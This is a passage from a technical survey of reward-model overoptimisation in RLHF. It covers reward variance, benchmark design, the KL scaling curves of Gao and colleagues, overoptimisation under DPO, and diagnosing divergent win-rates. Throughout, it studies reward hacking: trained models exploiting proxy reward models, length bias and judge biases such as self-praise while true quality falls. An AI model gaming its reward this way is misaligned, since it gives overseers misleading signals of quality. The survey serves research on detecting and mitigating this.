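$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $d$ = 0.5, so half of any gain in proxy reward would be a gain in gold reward. At 86%, the share would be 82%. In the four-response example, however, the β = 0.5 model gains 1.59 in mean proxy reward and loses 0.58 in mean gold reward. The prediction fails because the proxy reward has one large error on response D rather than independent noise, and training makes D more likely. Some reward models in the experiments also departed from the predicted relationship, and models with similar accuracies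 had gold-reward curves that behaved differently as optimisation continued.

#### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified a property that accuracy misses altogether. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's own responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

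If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and training is slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the lower bound. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if it gives a high score to one good response.

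Suppose a second reward model in the four-response example scores A, B, C and D as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −1. It orders every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores under the starting model is 0.06, compared with 0.79 for the flawed reward model. If training can adjust each response's probability separately, the first small step of policy gradient raises mean gold reward eight times as fast with the flawed model. Part of this difference comes from the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. But even with its scores stretched to the same three-point range, the accurate model is still about three times slower. The accurate model's advantage appears later, when training with the flawed model starts to favour D.

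To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on preferences labelled by a larger reward model, which served as the gold standard. They varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the starting model and took the remaining pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores. All scores were on a common scale.

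| Pairs from the starting model | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Accurate, low variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 | 0.111 |
| Accuracy on the starting model's responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 100% |

They then trained a Pythia 2.8B model against each reward model. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the deliberately constructed reward model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively correlated with the gain. All of these correlations are imprecise because there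 were so few reward models.

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one proxy even worked better than training directly on the gold reward. Longer training reduced that advantage, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could then decline. Accurate reward models reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence, so accuracy still matters to a developer who wants to stay near the starting model.

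In the last two rows of the table, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs leads the other trained models on UltraFeedback responses, at 76.2%, but comes last on the starting model's own responses, at 58.7%. Reward models with this profile worked poorly for training language models and tended to cause overoptimisation. A public benchmark of stored responses would have ranked them near the top.

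No single reward model is best for every language model. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models against four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward varied with the starting model. The reward model with the highest variance had low accuracy, and training against it produced the largest increase in its own score but no matching gain in gold reward.

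#### What makes a benchmark informative

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for the cause in the design of the test pairs. They tested 14 public reward models under 16 designs in mathematics, where correctness gives a clear gold standard.

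For each reward model, they measured how far its best-of-n choices fell short of the gold standard's choices as $n$ grew to 1,024. They then asked how well each design's scores predicted this shortfall. With MetaMath-Mistral-7B as the language model and correct answers as the gold standard, the share of variation explained, $r^2$, was:

| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
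| One written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 0.94 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.94 |

In the last two rows, a reward model gets credit only if every preferred response scores above every rejected one. Across all the designs and both language models, $r^2$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.94. The reward models were the same every time, so how well accuracy predicts depends heavily on which pairs are used.

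RewardBench's mathematics section uses the first design. Its human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens, while step-by-step solutions from a model averaged 407.1. A reward model could tell them apart by length or style without checking any mathematics. Restyling a single response in three ways helped much less than collecting responses from several models.

A benchmark design that predicts best-of-n results very well may be less useful for reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues found that designs with an $r^2$ above 0.9 for the best-of-n shortfall could have an $r^2$ of only 0.74 for performance after PPO, where another design exceeded 0.83. They recommend using the shortfall to check a benchmark instead of tuning the benchmark to match it.

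*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adopted several of these ideas. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Scores are about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because of this format. A reward model that had an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each of the three wrong ones would score only 73%. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. A separate section contains questions with several correct answers, and penalises reward models whose scores differ more among the correct answers than between correct and wrong ones.

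Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The score was a weaker predictor of PPO results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a supervised model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models about as good as a DPO model that scored 60.3. The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, which may have hidden differences that appear later in training.

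Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the language model. This happened when the reward model was built from a different line of models than the one being trained, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model.

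#### Errors that do harm and errors that don't

Work from 2026 has looked for measures that predict downstream performance better than plain accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracy correlated with performance after RLHF at only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on three benchmarks. A score that also considers whether the reasoning is sound reached a correlation of 0.95 on one of them. Accuracy on that benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, so a strong correlation was unlikely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that it predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks do.

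Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. If a reward model overrates a bad response but still scores it below the average for the language model's responses, training will generally make that response rarer. Suppose the reward model in the four-response example gave D a score of 0.5. It would wrongly rank D above A, for an accuracy of 94%, but D would still score below the starting model's average of 0.775 and lose probability in training. Their harm-aware accuracy does not penalize such errors, so it would be 100%. With D's actual score of 3, it stays at 86%.

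Some reward errors can help training. In one simulation, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, training concentrates on it and stalls there for a long time. If the mediocre response is wrongly given −1, training shifts probability directly to the best response.

Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4 and some were negative. They conclude that adjusting accuracy may not be enough to evaluate reward models reliably.

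They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have a negligible effect, but the probability below which a response is rare enough shrinks exponentially as training continues. D begins at 5%, too rare for errors on it to lower the reward model's accuracy much, but at β = 0.5 it is the most common answer.

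## How true quality rises and falls as optimisation continues

In the four-response example, mean gold reward rises from 0.70 to a peak of 0.83, when the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.165 nats. It falls back to 0.70 by 0.59 nats and keeps falling, while mean proxy reward rises throughout. A plot of gold reward against KL divergence therefore shows how far to optimise against a given reward model. Gao and colleagues produced the first careful plots of this kind for language models.

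Such a plot would need a very large number of human labels, because every point needs its own comparisons and neighbouring points differ only slightly. Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

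### The two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. The constants with subscripts are fitted to each curve and are unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and the fitted β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both curves begin at zero, which is the starting model's average score.

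At the peak, the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the heights:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at $d$ = | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
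| KL at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta^2)$ | $e^{2\alpha/\beta - 2}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is where the maximum occurs, not how high it is.

True quality can peak at very different KL divergences for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, as an example with invented constants shows. In this example, α is 1 for both methods. If β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at $d$ = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain is 1.25. If β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the peak is at 20.1 nats and the gain is 1.79.

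The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several alternatives, and it can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

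The curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples it picked an answer about tornadoes (gold score −0.34), and with 30,000 it picked one about potholes (0.55).

### Why KL cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar gold reward, and it reached a higher KL before overoptimising. Best-of-n samples from the starting model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step builds on the changes made by earlier steps, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL may come from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward.

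A KL of 10 nats could therefore be well before the peak for a PPO model and well past it for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method, but not between methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

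Two methods can reach different gold rewards at the same KL even if neither wastes any of it. In the four-response example, best-of-4 has a KL of 0.573 nats, a mean gold reward of 1.10 and a mean proxy reward of 1.84. The policy that maximises proxy reward at that KL has a lower mean gold reward, 0.71, and a slightly higher mean proxy reward, 1.91. Its proxy reward is higher because it makes more use of D's large score, producing D about 30% of the time. Best-of-4 uses only the order of the scores, so it produces D 19% of the time.

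#### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in a separate set of PPO runs. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the model settle at a lower KL, much like stopping the run early. The exact optimum of the penalised objective behaves the same way, since changing the penalty moves it along a single curve.

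The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without a matching rise in gold reward. This widened the gap between the two, so the other PPO experiments set the penalty to zero. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on training settings, and PPO already limits the size of each update. Still, the result suggests that a developer who can track a good independent judge during training could get a similar model without the penalty by choosing the right checkpoint.

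### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before gold reward fell. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, and only the fitted β shrank as proxies grew. Even a modest reduction in β moves the peak substantially, because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

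For gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as responses move away from those it learned from. If the errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward would be real, and gold reward would keep rising. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to such errors, and the smaller β of larger proxies to greater robustness.

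More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data didn't make up for the shortage. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass over 8,000.

Developers often collect new preferences from the partly trained model and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the effect of $k$ such rounds. They assumed that each round covers an equal part of the distance $d$ and that α and β stay the same, which gives

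$$R(d) = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With $k$ rounds, the peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, so ten rounds would multiply the best possible gain by ten. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely, so the formula must fail above some number of rounds, as Gao and colleagues note. They did not test it with repeated training.

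### DPO and related methods

DPO trains on stored pairs and has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can still get worse as training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of the penalty coefficient β for each method and model size.

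GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset, in random order. The win-rates are therefore measured against a fixed set of summaries, not against the starting model. Each win-rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

With all three methods, win-rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, most runs with a weak penalty had their highest win-rate a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, after which win-rate fell while KL kept rising. Each run had only a few checkpoints, so the exact peak is uncertain, but a developer who trained for one full pass and kept only the final model would have missed the peak.

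Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to these win-rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as that formula. These data therefore support a rise and fall with the square root of KL but do not determine the exact shape of the curve.

IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO or SLiC at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation. With the largest model, IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

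#### Length is only part of the problem

DPO tends to make responses longer, so Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version that discourages length, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win-rate still rose and then fell, and the overoptimisation may even have been worse. This version scored better than ordinary DPO after correction for length, but worse in the low-KL region. Training seems to have exploited other features besides length, because discouraging length should otherwise have removed the decline.

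They also measured how well length alone could explain the variation in log-ratios. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

#### How DPO can overoptimise without a reward model

In Zhang and Ranganath's example, DPO favoured a bad response that was absent from the data. This can happen because the loss depends only on responses in the stored pairs. If none of the pairs in the four-response example included D, a model could have the same loss whether it gave D 5% or 95% of the time.

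Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They first trained it on three example sequences, then on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in neither the examples nor the preference. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, which is expected when many solutions have the same loss.

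The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that win-rates were better when the fall was moderate and worse when it was larger. A developer therefore can't tell from a fall alone whether training has gone too far.

#### New pairs during training

DPO can also use new pairs of responses sampled from the model as it trains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this online version on creative writing with Qwen3 models. Smaller judge models picked the preferred story in each new pair. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had also labelled the smaller judges' training data, evaluated the results.

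In one run, a 4-billion-parameter writer was trained on the verdicts of a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering. From step 320 to step 460, the writer's Elo rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, but its Elo rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. Converted to win-rates, these changes mean that the training judge would prefer the step-460 model's story 72% of the time, while the gold judge would prefer the step-320 model's story 85% of the time.

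The gold rating declined less with judges that answered without reasoning. In eight matched comparisons, it fell by an average of 60 points from its peak to the end of training, compared with 130 for judges that reasoned. The judges without reasoning also produced the higher peak in seven of the eight, even though they were less accurate on stored pairs. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain these results.

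A run can also end before overoptimisation becomes visible. Raychev and colleagues found that, with a judge that did not reason, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. These results don't show how much lower β could go before it began to do harm.

#### Whether larger language models overoptimise sooner

The three studies' results appear to conflict on how the language model's size affects when true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger model gained less because it started from a higher gold reward. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked first, at about step 130, followed by the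 4-billion-parameter model at about step 320. The two smaller models were still near their peaks when the runs ended.

These findings are compatible. DPO's implicit reward comes from the language model itself, so a larger language model also means a larger reward model, which is harder to exploit. Raychev and colleagues kept the judge fixed and measured optimisation in training steps instead of KL divergence. A larger model may move further from its starting point in each step.

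### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. The model has a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (earlier sections used σ for the logistic function). Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A higher $p$ makes comparisons for one prompt more useful for others.

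The preference data consist of $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen without knowing the rewards or the next prompt. If the trained model stays within an average of $K$ nats of the starting model, its gain in mean gold reward is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two separate limits, and the lower one applies.

The first comes from the KL budget. The starting model in this setup has no information about the rewards, so the rewards $R$ of its responses have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard inequality holds for any $t > 0$:

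$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[t(R-\mu)\big] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big]$$

For normal rewards, the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This part of the bound grows with the square root of KL, as gold reward does early in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

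The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one gives no gain on average. A model can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant compared responses. Their highest reward exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ on average, because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

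Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, $p$ is 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons. About 2,000 of the compared responses are relevant to a prompt, and log 2,001 is 7.6. The gain can't exceed 3.9, and increasing the KL budget beyond 7.6 nats doesn't raise that limit. With ten times as much data, the limit on the gain rises only to 4.45, and the largest useful budget rises by 2.3 nats.

#### From the bound to a KL budget

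The bound levels off as $K$ increases but never falls. If the proxy scored each response with the best estimate of its gold reward that the data allow, mean proxy reward would equal mean gold reward on average, and a larger budget would not lower gold reward. A real proxy can overrate responses, as with D, so gold reward can peak well before $K$ reaches the data limit.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which the gain keeps growing, up to a constant factor, until the budget reaches $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$. For a fixed $p$ and very large $M$, this value is about half the upper limit. With the numbers above, it is only 1.5 nats, while the upper limit is 7.6. Since $p$ is also unknown for any real dataset, the theory is a better guide to how slowly the budget should grow with more data than to its size.

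#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. To evaluate the proxies, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-$n$ with different values of $n$. They recorded the highest mean gold reward each proxy reached and fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results for ten dataset sizes.

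With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. Formulas using $\log M$, $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ instead explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively. The benefit of additional comparisons therefore diminishes much faster than a square-root formula would predict.

The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ rises only from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range its square root is almost a straight line, differing from one at the midpoint by about 4% of its total rise. The difference between the two fits was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, but it was for the two larger ones with noiseless labels.

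Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. $\log M$ now fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy (95.4% against 95.1% with best-of-n), but slightly worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy (95.7% against 96.3%). All the fits to the noisy labels fall below the 97% to 99% range given in the paper's abstract.

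The larger datasets also had more varied prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from this variety, and 300,000 comparisons on only a few prompts might have helped much less. The fits also describe only the height of the peak. They don't show whether the KL at the peak grows with $\log M$, which a developer setting a budget would most want to know.

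Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against the proxies. Their second method, exponential tilting, gives more weight to sampled responses with high proxy scores, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. PPO uses KL very differently from best-of-n, so these results may not apply to it. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Whether a larger model can stand in for people

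All four studies used a model to measure true quality. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* gives the usual justification. One can think of human judgement as a very large reward model that developers imitate with a smaller one, so a small proxy that imitates a large gold model should have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The comparison captures errors that come from imitating a more complex judge with limited data. It misses errors in the gold model itself, whether they match people's mistaken choices or are unique to the model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not match what people really want, and that reward models may be too similar to each other for the results to transfer. In their riddle example, the gold model scored the answer about potholes above "A sponge".

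If the gold model shares the proxy's errors, the measured curve can hide the fall completely. For example, the second reward model from the section on judges scores A, B and C correctly but gives D 1.5 instead of −1. If it were the gold model, its mean score would rise from 0.83 for the starting model to 1.60 at β = 0.5, while the true mean fell from 0.70 to 0.12. Optimisation would appear to have nearly doubled quality. Proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so they are likely to inherit its errors, and published curves may peak too late and too high.

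#### Checks against human labels

Recent checks show that reward models vary widely in how often they agree with people. *DualEval (2026)* compared two reward models with human votes, excluding ties. A proprietary model picked the human winner in 74% of 195 coding pairs and 88% of 120 mathematics pairs, while a public model did so in 57% and 71%. In the largest group, 376 pairs on general topics, the proprietary model agreed with the voters 74% of the time and the public one 60%. A gold curve based on the public model would therefore be a poor measure of what these voters wanted in coding.

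Reward models agree with people more often when they are confident. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions (2025)* tested several reward models on six datasets of human preferences, and the models' choices closely matched the human ones on the pairs where the models were most confident. Confidence is a less reliable sign of agreement after optimisation, because training favours responses with very high scores whether or not those scores are right. In the four-response example, the reward model assigns a 95% probability to people preferring D to A.

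Both checks used stored pairs. To validate a gold curve, people would have to compare responses from several points along it, including points past the supposed peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization (2025)* includes a test meant to be more realistic than one that uses a synthetic gold model, but it uses GPT-4o instead of people because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run.

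Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was trained on Reddit users' votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. That figure doesn't show how well it judges stories written by an optimised model. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint trained without judge reasoning had the same opening line. A judge that is given only two stories at a time can't detect this repetition, though a person who read twenty of them would notice it.

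A different model, with 235 billion parameters, also compared the best checkpoints of models trained with and without judge reasoning. Converted to win-rates, the gold ratings predicted that the models trained without it would win about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. These models won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. The second judge used different instructions, and the gold judge had selected the checkpoints, which tends to inflate its ratings of them. Even so, the large advantage in the gold ratings was not detectable with a second judge from the same model family.

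In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, labelers came to disagree with the reward model, which is direct human evidence that true quality eventually falls as optimisation continues. Human judgements have not yet confirmed the shape of the fitted curves, or the KL at which they peak, in any of the experiments described here.

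## When the measurements disagree

In the four-response example, the measurements point in different directions as β falls:

| | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.81 | 2.49 |
| Mean gold reward | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Win-rate by proxy reward | 50% | 62.6% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Win-rate by gold reward | 50% | 54.8% | 53.5% | 35.4% |
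| KL from the starting model (nats) | 0 | 0.113 | 0.461 | 1.456 |
| Reward-model accuracy, pairs from the starting model | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Reward-model accuracy, pairs from the model itself | 86% | 69% | 46% | 11% |
| Implicit-reward accuracy | all ties | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Likelihood ranking accuracy | 14% | 79% | 89% | 86% |

Both rewards and both win-rates rise from the starting model to β = 2. As β falls further, mean gold reward and the gold win-rate fall, while the proxy win-rate keeps rising. A developer who had only the training reward model and a stored set of labelled pairs would see nothing wrong with the model at β = 0.5, although it gives its worst answer more than half the time.

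*The Alignment Ceiling*, an early position paper by Lambert and Calandra, calls this problem objective mismatch. Developers use different metrics to fit the reward model, train the language model and evaluate the result, and they tend to assume that a rising reward means a better model. Nobody has proved that these metrics must move together, so when they diverge, developers have to find out why.

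### Only the proxy win-rate rises

If the win-rate rises under the training reward model but stays flat or falls under an independent judge, the language model has probably learned to exploit the reward model. But the judge may instead be too inconsistent to detect a real gain, or it may apply a different standard, such as correctness when the reward model has learned to reward friendliness.

You can tell these apart by sampling new pairs of responses from the trained model, asking people to label them, and checking how often the reward model and the judge each agree with the labels. The decline in the reward model's accuracy would be clear even if the labels were noisy. In the example, if people chose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to gold rewards, the reward model would match 69% of their choices on the starting model's pairs, 58% at β = 2, 41% at β = 1 and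 14% at β = 0.5. If the reward model keeps agreeing with people and the judge doesn't, the problem is in the judge.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* which reward-model errors are most harmful. They train with a variant of GRPO, so an error matters most when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average score, much as in Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy. For the starting model in the example, this happens only to D, which makes up 5% of responses. At β = 1, the mean proxy reward has risen to 1.81, so B's score of 1 is now below average, although its gold reward is still above the gold average of 0.76. B and D together make up 51% of the β = 1 model's responses, and further training without a penalty would push both in the wrong direction.

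Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response's score across the average, and give less weight to responses for which a small change would be enough. The calculation needs no labels, so a developer could also use it to choose which responses people should check first. However, it may miss an error like the one on D, whose score is far above the average.

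Some exploits are obvious to anyone who reads the responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning failures, describes runs in which the reward stays flat or climbs, KL rises, and the responses turn into loops or nonsense while scores from an independent judge fall. It attributes these failures to rewarding surface features, such as keywords or format, combined with a weak KL penalty.

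An independent judge can miss an exploit if the test prompts are too different from the training task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave judges known biases, such as a preference for responses that praise themselves, and used those judges to train models. Models that exploited a bias did worse than a cleanly trained model on benchmarks close to their training task, but some lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. A score that barely drops on general prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned an exploit. Some biases were never exploited, so finding a bias in a reward model doesn't prove that the trained model exploits it.

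Several judges are better than one, but comparing their results requires treating ties the same way. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained model with the model before training. A majority vote of the language-model judges gave 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses, while a majority vote of the human annotators gave 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. If ties count as half a win, the win-rates are 75% and 71%, which are much closer than the percentages of wins alone. If ties are left out, the humans favoured the trained model slightly more often than the language models did. The annotators were few and not experts, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

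### Accuracy rises and win-rate falls

Chen and colleagues found this disagreement in trained models, and it also appears in the example between β = 2 and β = 1. The usual cause is that the stored pairs don't contain the responses the model now gives. Another possible cause is that the people who labelled the pairs and the win-rate judge apply different standards.

A quick test is to run the judge on the stored pairs. If it often disagrees with the labels, win-rate and preference accuracy have different targets, and their disagreement doesn't support any conclusion about training. If it agrees with the labels, the accuracy can be computed again on labelled pairs of the trained model's responses. A much lower accuracy on these pairs means that the model now produces responses the stored pairs don't cover.

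### Answers get longer as win-rate rises

A length-controlled win-rate helps show whether longer answers win on content or on length alone, but it doesn't explain why training made the answers longer.

One cause is a fixed reward model with a bias that training can keep exploiting. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained two models from the same supervised starting point. With a fixed reward model, mean response length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. With a reward model that was refitted throughout training, it grew only from 553 to 648 and lengths stayed much closer to those of the expert responses, so the task evidently didn't require the longer answers.

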